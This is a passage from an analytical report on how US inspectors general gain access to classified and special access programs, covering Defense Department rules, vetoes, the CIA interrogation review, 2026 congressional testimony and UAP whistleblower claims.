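| Regular reports on refusals | None | In each semiannual report to Congress |
| Subpoenas for testimony | Yes, except from current federal employees | None |

The House bill would have let IGs make former employees and contractors testify. An IG would first have needed approval from a panel of three other IGs, and the Attorney General could have stopped a subpoena that would interfere with an ongoing investigation.

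Grassley wanted this power because an employee could escape an IG's questions by retiring. Senator Patrick Leahy insisted on removing it. He argued that Congress should grant such powers sparingly because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Grassley said he had spent a year offering Leahy compromises and a floor debate on the question. The final Act left the power out.

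The Defense Department's IG has had this power since 2010, and its experience suggests that Leahy's fears were exaggerated. By late 2015, that IG had considered eight requests for testimonial subpoenas, rejecting two and approving six. The office served only two, because the other four witnesses, including a former Secretary of Defense, agreed to talk after first declining. So the power seems to work mainly as a threat, though eight requests are too few to rule out abuse. Other IGs lack this power, so Ashcroft and Yoo could decline to be interviewed in the review of the warrantless surveillance program.

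In September 2018 the House took up a separate bill to give the power to other IGs, but it did not become law. The Congressional Record's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) contains the bill's text.

### The duty to report refusals

Section 4 of the Act requires each IG's semiannual report to describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence, including incidents in which the agency has "restricted or significantly delayed access to information" and the agency's justification for doing so. This requirement is now codified in section 405 of title 5.

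The reference to delay is useful for secret programs, where an agency may stall an IG's read-in without formally refusing it. Section 4 requires the IG to report the delay itself to Congress, along with the agency's justification or the fact that it gave none.

IGs must also describe every audit, inspection and evaluation that they have closed without disclosing it to the public. Committees can therefore learn that a review took place even when most of its contents are secret.

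Reporting twice a year is slower than sections 218 and 540 had required, which was within five days of a violation. Unless the IG chooses to write sooner, Congress may now learn about a refusal months later, when the inquiry has already stalled. IGs also can't report a refusal involving an unacknowledged program they have never heard of, and those who have heard of the program may not be able to describe the dispute in public.

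The reports are also hard to use as a measure of how well the Act works. Each IG reports separately, and the Act doesn't require anyone to count refusals across agencies. A rise in reported refusals could mean that agencies are refusing access more often or that IGs are more willing to report it.

The Project On Government Oversight reported in *Inspector General Empowerment Act Passage Already Helping Our Federal Watchdogs* that leaders of the IGs' council had told a House committee that the new law was helping them get important documents. These leaders were in a good position to know, but their council had pressed for the law, and they testified too soon after its passage for the semiannual reports to show a pattern.

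## How Defense Department inspectors enter special access programs

The 2016 Act gave the Defense Department's IG a right to timely access but kept the read-in requirement and the Secretary's veto. In 2024 the department rewrote its rules on special access programs (SAPs) and the IG's access to records. Under the new rules, only the Secretary of Defense can refuse the IG a record, and anyone who wants him to do so has 15 working days to object. The inspector must still be read in first, and the rules set no deadline for that.

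### An early failure: the A-12 aircraft

In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract of about $4 billion to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. The work was done inside a special access program. In April 1990, after a review of major aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on course. Weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the contract's price ceiling. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, before it had flown.

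A Navy inquiry found that the program's managers had given their superiors forecasts more optimistic than the data supported. At least one Pentagon cost analyst had projected a large overrun, but the warning did not reach Cheney before he testified.

Secrecy only partly explains this. Managers of unclassified weapons programs hide bad news too, and the Navy's inquiry concluded that the cause was a habit of optimism not unique to the Navy. But special access reduced the number of people who could compare the forecasts with the data. An inspector with access could probably have made that comparison from the contractors' cost reports, without knowing much about stealth.

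Secrecy also made the dispute over the cancellation harder to settle. The contractors argued that the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging such a defense, the court should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

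### Who runs the programs

The present system dates from 12 September 2024. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), a directive, sets up the bodies in charge of SAPs. An instruction issued the same day contains most of the procedures.

An umbrella SAP, the top tier of the system, only groups other SAPs. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the secrets are held in "content SAPs" at the lowest possible tier. An inspector with access to an umbrella who doesn't inherit access to the tiers below would therefore see little more than an outline of the program.

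Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can create an umbrella, and the department must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days beforehand. The director of the SAP Central Office can create compartments and sub-compartments if a working group of SAP officials agrees, but the Deputy Secretary must approve if the information is "new and novel". A newly identified secret normally starts in a temporary umbrella, and the organization that owns the secret has 45 days to propose a permanent place for it. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver.

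The Central Office is probably the most useful part of this system for an IG. Its director is a general, an admiral or a senior civilian who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The office keeps a single database of who has access to which programs, so it can confirm that a program exists unless someone has kept it out of official records. The director can also approve access to any SAP, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has expressly withheld that power. An inspector can therefore get access through the director even when a program's manager would rather refuse it.

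Each SAP also has a cognizant authority, a senior official whose organization uses the SAP to protect its secrets. An oversight authority makes sure that the work stays within its approved scope and does not duplicate another program. Four under secretaries and the director of the Central Office serve as oversight authorities. An official who holds both roles for the same program must coordinate his oversight with the other oversight authorities. This oversight is supervision by management, and an IG's work is meant to be independent of it.

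The Deputy Secretary chairs the senior committee for SAPs, which includes under secretaries, senior officers of each service, the general counsel and the department's chief cost analyst. The IG does not sit on it or on either of the two groups below it. This makes sense because an IG who helped approve programs would later have to audit those decisions. But the IG's staff also don't routinely hear about new programs.

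Every year the committee reviews whether each SAP still needs special protection and whether each waived program should stay waived. It also considers whether a program is ready to be shared with military commanders, other agencies or foreign governments. The committee is not assigned to assess waste or misconduct, so it largely leaves finding them to auditors and inspectors.

### Getting the first inspector in

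When inspectors from the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) want records from a special access program, they must submit a form called a program access request to the Central Office. *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information*, an instruction that took effect on 13 November 2024, sets this rule. The OIG drafted the instruction, and Robert Storch, then the inspector general, approved it.

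The September instruction still requires a nomination from someone who already has access to the same program. An OIG colleague with access can presumably nominate the inspector. Otherwise the nomination must come from the program or from someone else with access, such as an official at the Central Office. The OIG can therefore add others much more easily once one of its staff has access.

Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), a vetting official checks that the nomination package is complete, and a security officer for the program recommends approval or refusal. An officer who recommends refusal must explain why in writing. The approval authority also coordinates with the program's manager, among others, before deciding. So even if the Central Office makes the final decision, the people under review will probably learn that an inspector is coming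 and have a chance to object. The written explanation gives the OIG some protection, because the IG can show it to the Deputy Secretary.

There are two ways in which the department already avoids repeating this process for every program:

- Each year the Deputy Secretary approves a list of positions whose holders have access to all of the department's SAPs. The list goes by organization and duty position, so a new holder of a listed post would not have to justify access program by program. The public rules don't identify the positions. If the IG's post is on the list, the first problem in any review, getting somebody inside, has largely disappeared.
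- The Central Office runs a separate process for specialists such as contract auditors and polygraph examiners. It gives them the information they need for their work while limiting detailed briefings about the program. OIG reviews are not among the examples in the directive, though the examples aren't exhaustive.

The second approach would suit an auditor who only needs to check invoices, but it would work poorly for an investigation into whether a program is lawful, because the inspectors would need to understand what the program does.

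Access can also lapse when a program ends. The department may archive a finished SAP whose secrets still need protection, which ends all inherited access. Only the SAP offices responsible for the program and the Central Office keep access, and they can admit others "as necessary to inform current activities". An IG who begins an investigation after a program closes would need a new read-in, and an investigation of past misconduct does not clearly fit that standard.

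The OIG still has easier access than the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Approval authorities may admit GAO staff for specific projects, but unless a law requires the work, the Central Office must first consult the chair and ranking member of the relevant defense committee.

### The lost presumption of need to know

For eleven years, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) provided that eligible employees with audit, investigative or statutory oversight duties for SAPs "must be deemed to have need to know". They were to receive "effective and sufficient access", but only when an approval authority judged that access necessary for their duties.

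The second part weakened the first. An approval authority had to accept that auditing a program was a reason to know about it, but could still decide how much of the program the auditor needed to see. The rule still helped because an official who wanted to refuse access had to argue against a stated policy.

The Department of Defense instruction issued in September 2024 cancelled the 2013 version and dropped its rule that having oversight duties establishes need to know. The new directive issued that month does not contain the rule either. It says only that a candidate must have a valid need to know and must contribute to a program's "execution or oversight", so oversight is an accepted reason for access but no longer establishes need to know.

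The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010) also required the IG to keep enough dedicated, SAP-trained staff to inspect, investigate, evaluate and audit these programs. The 2024 directive omits this provision too, and its list of responsibilities has no entry for the IG.

The change does not appear to be aimed at the IG, since the 2010 directive gave similar staffing duties to the department's contract auditors, weapons testers and lawyers, and the department dropped most of those too. The reform behind the 2024 documents mainly aimed to group programs more sensibly and share them more widely with commanders and allies. Whoever removed the two provisions may have thought them unnecessary. But the directive no longer requires the OIG to have a standing group of SAP-trained staff, and without one the OIG would have to assemble such a group each time it looked at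 a program.

The November instruction partly makes up for the loss. According to the Department of Defense, OIG staff must have timely access to records "regardless of classification", and no official, employee, contractor or service member may deny it except as the law allows. Finding that an inspector has no need to know would have the same effect as denying access, so on this reading, a program manager who does so is using a power that belongs to the Secretary.

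A program manager could answer that the same instruction requires components to grant requests from OIG staff who are "eligible" under security policy, and that someone who hasn't been read in isn't eligible. The instruction also requires the IG to ensure that inspectors have the proper clearance and access when they request classified records. Those passages make it harder to argue that the November instruction simply overrides the September one.

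The OIG probably has the better legal argument, since its right of access is statutory. A practical compromise would let approval authorities check an inspector's clearance and background but let the IG decide who needs the information. The department's rules don't separate these two decisions, so the dispute could come up again with each new program.

### A request, step by step

Suppose OIG evaluators want to know whether the Air Force tested a secret drone properly before ordering more. They need test data from a sub-compartment that none of them has access to. They submit access requests to the Central Office and ask the Air Force for the data.

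| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide on the read-in | Approval authority | None in either 2024 instruction |
| Hand over the data or object in writing | Secretary of the Air Force | 15 workdays after receiving the request |
| Send the objection to the Secretary of Defense | IG | 15 workdays after receiving it |
| Uphold or reject the objection | Secretary of Defense | None |
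| Report a veto to Congress | IG | 30 days |
| Give Congress the reasons | Secretary of Defense | 30 days after the IG's statement |

Only the head of the component, in this case the Secretary of the Air Force, can object. A program manager or colonel with doubts has to persuade his superiors to raise the objection. It must rest on one of three legal grounds: a statute that expressly limits the IG's access, the separate rules on grand jury material, or the Secretary of Defense's veto. The Air Force can't object just because the data are embarrassing or the request is a nuisance.

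The two 15-day periods total six working weeks, which is quick compared with the FBI dispute and more definite than the IG Act's term "timely".

But the deadlines cover only part of the process. The Air Force might argue that its 15 days don't start until the evaluators have their read-ins, because they aren't eligible to receive the data before then. If so, a slow approval authority could delay the procedure without anyone lodging an objection. The Secretary of Defense also has no deadline. His silence doesn't count as a refusal, but the Air Force keeps the data until he decides.

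The Department of Defense also addressed attorney-client privilege, an issue Congress had left open in 2016. Under the department's policy, OIG staff may see privileged material held by a component, and giving it to them does not waive the privilege. Department lawyers so have less reason to withhold legal memos about a program, although the department's view of waiver would not bind a court. The OIG still cannot demand disclosure of what a service member tells a private lawyer, an assigned defense lawyer or a chaplain.

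### The Secretary's veto

The veto dates from 1982, when Congress created the Defense Department's IG, and is now in section 408 of title 5. The Secretary may stop an audit or investigation, bar access to particular information, or block a subpoena, if the inquiry requires information about:

- sensitive operational plans;
- intelligence matters;
- counterintelligence matters;
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are still conducting; or
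- other matters whose disclosure would constitute a serious threat to national security.

The Secretary must also decide that the prohibition is necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States. Both conditions would be easy to meet for a SAP. The department creates these programs for information it considers exceptionally vulnerable or threatened, so the last ground on the list could cover almost any of them. Section 408 gives the IG no way to appeal the Secretary's judgment.

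The duty to explain a veto to Congress restrains the Secretary. Within 30 days of a veto, the IG must send a statement about it to the armed services and government oversight committees of both houses, and to other appropriate committees. The Secretary then has 30 days to give the same committees his reasons. Because Congress hears first from the IG, whose inquiry he stopped, it is harder for him to present the veto as routine.

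A veto of an inquiry into a waived SAP would be harder to report, because the government oversight committees are entitled to the IG's statement but nobody on them has standing access to the program. The IG could tell them that the Secretary had stopped an inquiry but probably not what it was about.

The Department of Defense directive requires anyone with SAP access, including the OIG's own staff, to notify the Central Office when briefing a member of Congress or congressional staff on SAP material. The directive doesn't require them to ask permission, so it doesn't prevent the IG from reporting, but the department will know which committees the IG is talking to.

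There appears to be no public record of a Secretary of Defense using the veto. This is weak evidence that none ever has, because the statements to Congress could be classified. If use of the veto is as rare as it seems, one reason may be that a slow read-in can hold up an inquiry just as well, as it did in the warrantless surveillance program.

### What the inspectors have produced

Staff from the DoD Office of Inspector General have gained access to special access programs (SAPs). The clearest public evidence is the office's *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* (2019), which examined how well the department protects SAP secrets that contractors hold.

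A separate agency, then called the Defense Security Service, normally inspects contractors' security. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can excuse it from inspecting a particular SAP, in which case the military service or other component that runs the program inspects the contractor it hired. The OIG looked at these "carved-out" programs.

The evaluation ran from October 2017 to December 2018. The evaluators visited the Central Office, the Air Force's investigators, the Defense Security Service and a sample of contractors, including a medium-sized, foreign-owned company. At the contractors' sites, they used the same checklist as the department's own SAP inspectors. They checked the handling of Top Secret material, training, staff vetting, cybersecurity, physical security and contracting, but skipped a list of special topics for lack of time. They chose the sites by judgment, so they could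 not reliably estimate the failure rate across all contractors.

In April 2019 John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents called The Black Vault, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The OIG released parts of it that August, including the objective, the methods and the rules that the evaluators applied. It withheld the names of the companies, the numbers of contractors and visits, and the findings on whether the contractors were guarding their secrets properly.

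In the released text, the OIG said that it would send the final report to the official responsible for internal controls at the Central Office. OIG reports usually include that sentence when the evaluators have found weaknesses, but the text just before it is missing, so it is only a guess that they found any here.

The evaluation is good evidence that the OIG can get into SAPs, but it wasn't a hard test. Program managers have good reason to welcome a review of how well contractors keep secrets. The director of the Central Office even sent the evaluators questions, which they answered in an appendix. A review of whether a program works or is legal would better test the department's willingness to admit inspectors.

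When the OIG published its 2019 evaluation, it noted that the subject had not been covered in the previous five years. The subject has become more important since then. The Department of Defense plans to end the separate agency's security oversight of SAP contractors by July 2029 and leave all of it to the components, an arrangement that used to be the exception. Fewer outsiders will then check these contractors, and the OIG will be one of those that remain.

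Another inquiry concerned the department's chief information officer for SAPs, whose office handles their computer systems. Dille, a journalist at the trade publication MeriTalk, reported on a memo in which the OIG said it would examine whether that office had followed the rules when it made contracts and other agreements with six defense companies under a project called the Industry Connections Initiative. Dille could not find out why the OIG was interested, because the program was classified. Still, the OIG had published the project's name, the number of companies and the question it was examining, so it can evidently announce some inquiries into classified programs without revealing classified details.

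The Army and the Air Force also have their own auditors working inside SAPs. In 2024 the OIG published notices of two reviews of their work:

- The DoD Office of Inspector General's *External Peer Review of Air Force Audit Agency Special Access Program Projects* (2024), dated 18 April.
- The DoD Office of Inspector General's *External Peer Review of Army Audit Agency Special Access Program Projects* (2024), dated 29 August, which covered the three years to the end of 2022.

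A peer review checks whether an audit office follows professional standards. It normally ends with a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. The public notices for these two reviews omit the ratings, the number of SAPs the auditors examined, and what they found there.

The notices show that the services audit SAPs often enough to have a quality-control system worth reviewing. These auditors may know the programs better than the OIG's staff, who cover the whole department. But they work for the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force, whose programs they audit, and they lack an IG's independence and direct access to Congress. The peer reviews let the OIG check the auditors' methods, but they don't replace an OIG audit of the programs themselves.

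### Complaints from inside, and the changes of 2025

An IG can't ask to enter a program without knowing it exists, so IGs rely heavily on people inside to report problems. The Defense Department's January 2025 manual forbids them to report fraud, waste or corruption in a SAP through ordinary channels. They must use the channels and phone numbers that their component's SAP security director provides. SAP facilities must display this information, and nobody needs a manager's approval to make a report.

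The restriction is partly reasonable, because a call to an ordinary hotline could expose the program. But it lets an official responsible for a program's security choose where complaints about the program go, and the rule doesn't require that they go to the OIG. Adding a secure OIG number to every notice would be an easy improvement.

Another rule could tip off the people under investigation. The manual requires that administrative investigations or inquiries that may involve a SAP be reported to the Central Office and to the SAP office of the component concerned, and the provision has no exception for the OIG. If a witness or an official followed it literally during a confidential inquiry, the program's managers could learn of the inquiry before the inspectors were ready.

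In a speech on 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the IG system had been "weaponized" and announced an overhaul, promising an end to frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. The speech did not change the IG Act, which limits what the OIG may reveal about an employee who complains. But people in a SAP risk more than most complainants, because a small program has few possible sources and anyone who loses access also loses the job. Even the prospect of weaker anonymity could deter some of them from complaining.

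President Donald Trump dismissed Storch, the department's IG, and more than a dozen other IGs on 24 January 2025, about ten weeks after Storch's access instruction took effect. In September a federal judge found that the dismissals broke the law because the President had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the IGs. The dismissals didn't change section 408 or the IG's right of access, but they showed that an IG who presses a Secretary hard for access can lose the job before the dispute is over, despite the 15-day deadlines.

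The OIG, under an acting head, investigated Hegseth for sharing details of air strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined an interview and gave investigators a written statement instead. The OIG published its report in December 2025. The inquiry did not involve SAPs, but it exposed a weakness in the access procedure. The Secretary decides every disputed request, even when the records concern the Secretary's own conduct.

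## Inspectors general in the intelligence agencies

The inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community work under their own statutes rather than the IG Act. Both have a right to "all records", and Congress also specified that intelligence agencies may not refuse the community's IG access solely because information is compartmented. The CIA's IG was able to watch the tapes from the agency's secret interrogation program. But in *Statement for the Record*, the intelligence community's IG, Christopher Fox (2026), told the House intelligence committee that his access law was "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

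### Two access laws

Until 1989, the CIA's Director selected its inspector general. Congress then created an office whose head the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector general has "direct access to all records" about the programs the office oversees, and access to any employee or contractor whose testimony the office needs. Employees or contractors who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts.

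Congress added the Intelligence Community IG in 2010, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this IG access to employees and contractors of every intelligence agency, and direct access to records about programs within the Director's responsibility. It also provides that the level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself, provide a sufficient rationale" for denying the IG those records.

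Under the Intelligence Community IG's statute, the classification or compartmentation of information is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to deny the IG access. The IG Act's access clause and the CIA statute have no such provision. It helps with a problem that Defense Department inspectors still face, where an official can argue that someone who hasn't been read in isn't eligible for the records. An official who refuses the Intelligence Community IG needs a further reason. The phrase "in and of itself" weakens this protection, because an official could say that the refusal also protects a source or that this particular inspector has no need to know. The need-to-know argument seems poor, since overseeing these programs is the IG's statutory duty, but the IG cannot test it in court.

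In another respect, the two intelligence IGs have a weaker right of access than other IGs, because the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 amended the IG Act but not their own statutes.

| | IG Act, since 2016 | CIA IG | Intelligence Community IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency records | "Timely access" to all | "Direct access" to all | "Direct access" to all |
| Classification and compartments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not a sufficient reason for refusal by themselves |
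| Other secrecy laws | Give way unless they name and limit the IG | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Requests to other agencies | Subject to existing legal restrictions | Subject to existing legal restrictions | The same, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree |

A CIA or ODNI lawyer could probably still rely on OLC's 2015 opinion on the meaning of "all records", for example to withhold wiretap transcripts from an inspector general auditing a counterintelligence program.

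The last row of the table is odd. In the same 2010 law, Congress stopped requiring the CIA's IG to get the Director's agreement before asking other agencies for help, but imposed that requirement on the new IG, whose work spans many more agencies.

Both IGs must report to the congressional intelligence committees immediately if they cannot get significant documents "after exhausting all possible alternatives". This can be quicker than waiting for a semiannual report, but an agency that keeps promising the documents can argue that the IG still has alternatives. Twice a year, each IG must also certify whether the office has had full and direct access to the information it needs.

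### The directors' vetoes

The CIA Director can stop the agency's IG from starting or finishing an audit, inspection or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The Director of National Intelligence can stop the Intelligence Community IG's inquiries in the same way, though that power doesn't expressly cover subpoenas. Either Director must first decide that the prohibition is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Neither statute defines "vital" or lists the subjects that qualify.

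Within seven days of using the veto, the Director must send the intelligence committees a classified statement of the reasons. The Director must tell the IG at the same time and, as far as protecting sources and methods allows, provide a copy of the statement. The IG may then send comments to the committees.

This is much faster than at the Defense Department, where Congress may not receive the Secretary's reasons until two months after a veto. The statement also goes to committees that routinely handle intelligence secrets, so the IG is less likely to have to explain the matter to members who aren't cleared to hear it. The disadvantage is that the committees hear first from the Director who stopped the inquiry.

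In 2016 Congress gave several department heads the power to withhold a single file while an inquiry continues, but it did not give either Director that power. A CIA Director who uses the veto to protect one file has to stop the whole inquiry and explain the decision to Congress within a week. That probably discourages formal refusals, but it also makes quiet delay more attractive.

The CIA Director can veto an inquiry or subpoena only after the IG has decided to open or issue it, and so can't rule out subjects in advance. Both IGs must notify the intelligence committees immediately when an inquiry focuses on certain senior officials, including the Directors. If a Director then vetoed an inquiry into his own conduct, the committees should already know about the inquiry.

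### Inside the CIA's interrogation program

The CIA captured its first important al-Qa'ida detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002. That August, the Justice Department advised the agency that ten "enhanced interrogation techniques" would not violate the law against torture. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water onto a cloth over a bound detainee's face to make him feel he is drowning.

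The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, learned of the program in November 2002, when the agency's head of operations told his office about it. The CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) recounts that in January 2003 the same official relayed allegations that officers had used unauthorized techniques on another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked the IG to investigate. The IG's office separately heard that some employees feared activities at an overseas site might violate human rights, and it opened a review that month.

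Helgerson had a legal right to "all records" throughout, but his office was unaware of the program for about eight months. Then one of the two officials to whom the Director had assigned the program told the office about it. An operations chief who saw nothing wrong might have told the IG much later.

During the review, in May 2003, the inspectors watched videotapes of interrogations and compared them with the interrogators' logs and cables. They counted 83 applications of the waterboard, most shorter than ten seconds. Some tapes were blank or broken, and the inspectors found that the tapes did not cover a 21-hour period that included two waterboard sessions.

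The inspectors also found that the interrogators weren't using the technique the Justice Department had approved. Its lawyers had been told that an interrogator would apply a small amount of water to the cloth in a controlled way, but the tapes showed interrogators continuously pouring large volumes. One of the psychologists involved acknowledged the difference and explained that the CIA's version was "for real". An inspector who had seen only the legal opinion could not have noticed the difference. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so no one could make the comparison today.

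The CIA Inspector General finished the review on 7 May 2004. Its other findings included these:

- An officer without interrogation training racked an unloaded handgun near al-Nashiri's head while he sat shackled, and later revved a power drill while he stood naked and hooded.
- Officers staged mock executions. In one, a guard dressed as a detainee lay on the ground as if shot, where a real detainee would see him.
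- Interrogators used the waterboard on Khalid Shaykh Muhammad, who had planned the September 11 attacks, far more often than the Justice Department's opinion had envisaged.
- CIA headquarters at first gave its officers inadequate guidance, though this improved considerably as problems came to light.

In the review, the CIA Inspector General credited the interrogation of detainees with intelligence that had helped the government identify and capture other terrorists. But the Inspector General concluded that it was hard to measure whether particular techniques had produced information that the agency would not have got otherwise.

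The IG could investigate and recommend changes but could not prosecute. His office referred the handgun and drill incidents to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute in September 2003. Ten days after finishing the review, the IG sent it to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board at the request of its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004). The Board could read about this program, although its members were not cleared for the warrantless surveillance program.

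Even with access to the CIA's records, the inspectors could not always establish what had happened. Witnesses described interrogators blowing cigar smoke in al-Nashiri's face, scrubbing him with a stiff brush and standing on his shackles, but others disputed these accounts or gave innocent explanations. Interviews revealed some things missing from the files, when officers admitted to mock executions that they had not reported to headquarters. The inspectors could question serving officers partly because an officer who refused risked dismissal.

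### Christopher Fox's testimony, June 2026

Fox's written statement of 24 June 2026 is much less encouraging. He wrote that his office can't look "directly under the hood" of the 18 intelligence organizations it oversees, because they control their own systems, staff and records. He accused many career officers of "agentic tribalism", meaning loyalty to their own agency over the mission, and said his office routinely met tactics of "delay, deter, deny". Fox had been IG for less than nine months when he made the statement. Before that he was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Inspector General* page.

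Fox described three investigations that had dragged on:

- In February 2023 his office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company. It waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute. The employee kept the job and the clearance meanwhile.
- In June 2021 a contractor searched the security profiles of 159 people without authorization. These contained personal histories and foreign contacts, which a foreign spy service could use to pick people to recruit. The office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before its first interview with the contractor, whose removal took another 15 months.
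- In March 2021 the office began investigating a former senior official who had joined a large contractor and was contacting serving employees to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The office could not compel him to testify, and did not interview him until December 2024.

These delays were serious, but by Fox's account none involved an agency refusing to produce a record. In the first two, his investigators were waiting for other investigators and prosecutors. He blamed his office's lack of law enforcement authority and of staff trained in criminal investigation. The FBI has both, but he said its agents often don't know the compartments and unacknowledged programs involved.

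His fourth example does concern records. In October 2025 a private citizen told ODNI staff that someone at another intelligence agency had committed crimes. ODNI shared a draft memo about the allegation with that agency, and the memo leaked to the press. The agency's security office then investigated the ODNI staff who handled the memo. Agency officials later admitted to Fox's team that they knew they had no authority to investigate ODNI staff on their own.

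In January 2026, Fox received a complaint about the agency's conduct, submitted as an "urgent concern", a category for serious problems that an intelligence employee wants to report to Congress. He had 14 days to judge whether the complaint was urgent and credible. He asked the agency, including its inspector general's office, for all records of its investigation. That office said it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review of the same matter eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day, Fox was not confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

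The sentence about compartments was no help here, because nobody had cited a compartment. The statute also requires IGs with overlapping cases to settle quickly who will take them, but that is difficult when one office doesn't disclose its case. A joint forum of intelligence IGs can discuss such disputes but has no authority over its members. (Classification can slow these complaints too: one about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, reached Fox's office in May 2025, was still in a safe that October according to SpyTalk, and was under scrutiny by lawmakers by the following February, as Bertrand (2026) reported for CNN.)

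None of the agencies appears to have replied publicly. The hearing was closed, and Fox did not name the agency in his fourth example, so outsiders have only his version. He was also asking Congress to expand his office's powers. Still, he gave dates and numbers that the committee could check.

### A right to records and the power to compel people

Fox's cases involve several kinds of refusal, and an intelligence IG has a different remedy for each.

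| What the IG wants | Legal tool | If the holder or witness refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intelligence agency's records | Right of access | The IG complains to the Director and then to the intelligence committees |
| A private company's records | Subpoena | A federal court can order the company to comply |
| An interview with a current employee or contractor | Duty to cooperate | The person can lose the job or contract |
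| An interview with a former official | A request | The IG cannot compel an answer |

The gap for former officials matters most where people kept few written records, as with the mock executions.

An IG who uses the threat of dismissal too early can also ruin a criminal case. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use statements that public employees made because they would otherwise have lost their jobs. Investigators therefore often wait to force an employee to talk until prosecutors have decided whether to bring a case. This is a likely reason for Fox's 19-month wait, though he doesn't say whether it was.

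He wants Congress to pass the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act, which Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the committee, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 9 June, according to Legis1. It would give Fox's office the law enforcement powers that other major IGs have. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) had already called the lack of criminal investigative authority a critical gap. The CIA's IG also lacks law enforcement powers. In 2017 Congress let that office's criminal investigators qualify for law enforcement pensions, but specified in a note to the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* that the change gave them no law enforcement authority.

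Fox told the committee that every case he described would move faster under the bill. His claim is plausible for the case of the contractor who searched the security files, because trained criminal investigators might not have needed to wait so long for the FBI. It is less clear for the firearm parts case, since the Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute.

Fox also said the bill would let his investigators compel testimony. But ordinary law enforcement powers, such as making arrests and carrying out search warrants, don't let an IG order a retired official to answer questions. Unless the bill grants the power to subpoena testimony, which the Defense Department IG has, Fox's investigators would need a prosecutor to call the witness before a grand jury, which is possible only in a criminal case.

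It's also not clear that police powers would have helped Fox in January 2026, when he needed another agency's records within two weeks. The explicit authority he requested to inspect all systems, with no exceptions for compartments or "novel technologies", would better address that problem. If inspectors could search an agency's case files themselves, they wouldn't have to rely on the agency to tell them that a file exists.

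## Claims of hidden programs on unidentified aerial phenomena

Fox's difficulty with files that an agency doesn't mention can also arise with a whole program. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. (Congress changed "aerial" to "anomalous" in 2022.) A former intelligence officer alleges that the government has hidden a program to recover and copy crashed craft. Congress gave a Pentagon office unusual access to investigate such claims, and the office reported finding no evidence for them. The officer's supporters answer that the office couldn't find a program missing from every list it checked, but no public evidence confirms his claim.

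### What Grusch alleged and what the inspector general found

David Grusch was an intelligence officer for 14 years. In 2019 the director of the Pentagon's UAP Task Force asked him to identify every SAP and controlled access program that the task force needed for its work. In *Opening Statement*, Grusch (2023) told a House subcommittee that while doing this he learned of a "multi-decade" program to retrieve and reverse-engineer crashed UAP, and that he was refused access to it. He was reporting what others had told him, though he said many of them had also shared photographs and official documents. Fortune (2023) reported that the Pentagon denied his claims.

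Grusch had already gone to two inspectors general. In May 2022 his lawyers, Charles McCullough and Bakaj, filed *Disclosure of Urgent Concern(s); Complaint of Reprisal* with the Intelligence Community IG, an office McCullough had once held. According to the complaint, Grusch told the Defense Department's IG in July 2021 that certain intelligence agencies were concealing UAP information from Congress. He believed that someone then revealed his identity, and that several agencies cancelled, delayed or denied his access to compartments in retaliation. The complaint doesn't mention crashed craft.

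The IG's determination isn't public. When the archive The Black Vault requested Grusch's communications with the IG, ODNI would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. The public knows about the determination mainly from a June 2023 statement by Grusch's lawyers, which appears in The Debrief's *Compass Rose Attorneys Formally End Association with UAP Whistleblower David Grusch*.

| Claim | What is known of the IG's finding |
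| --- | --- |
| Agencies improperly concealed information from Congress | "Urgent and credible", according to the lawyers |
| The information concerned recovered craft | No public finding; the lawyers' written disclosure did not cover it |
| Officials retaliated against Grusch | No public finding; the lawyers say they "successfully defended" him |

Grusch gives a broader account in a statement copied in *David Grusch's DOPSR Cleared Statement and IG Complaint*. He wrote that he had given the IG evidence under oath about recovered material, and that the IG found "this testimony" credible and urgent in July 2022.

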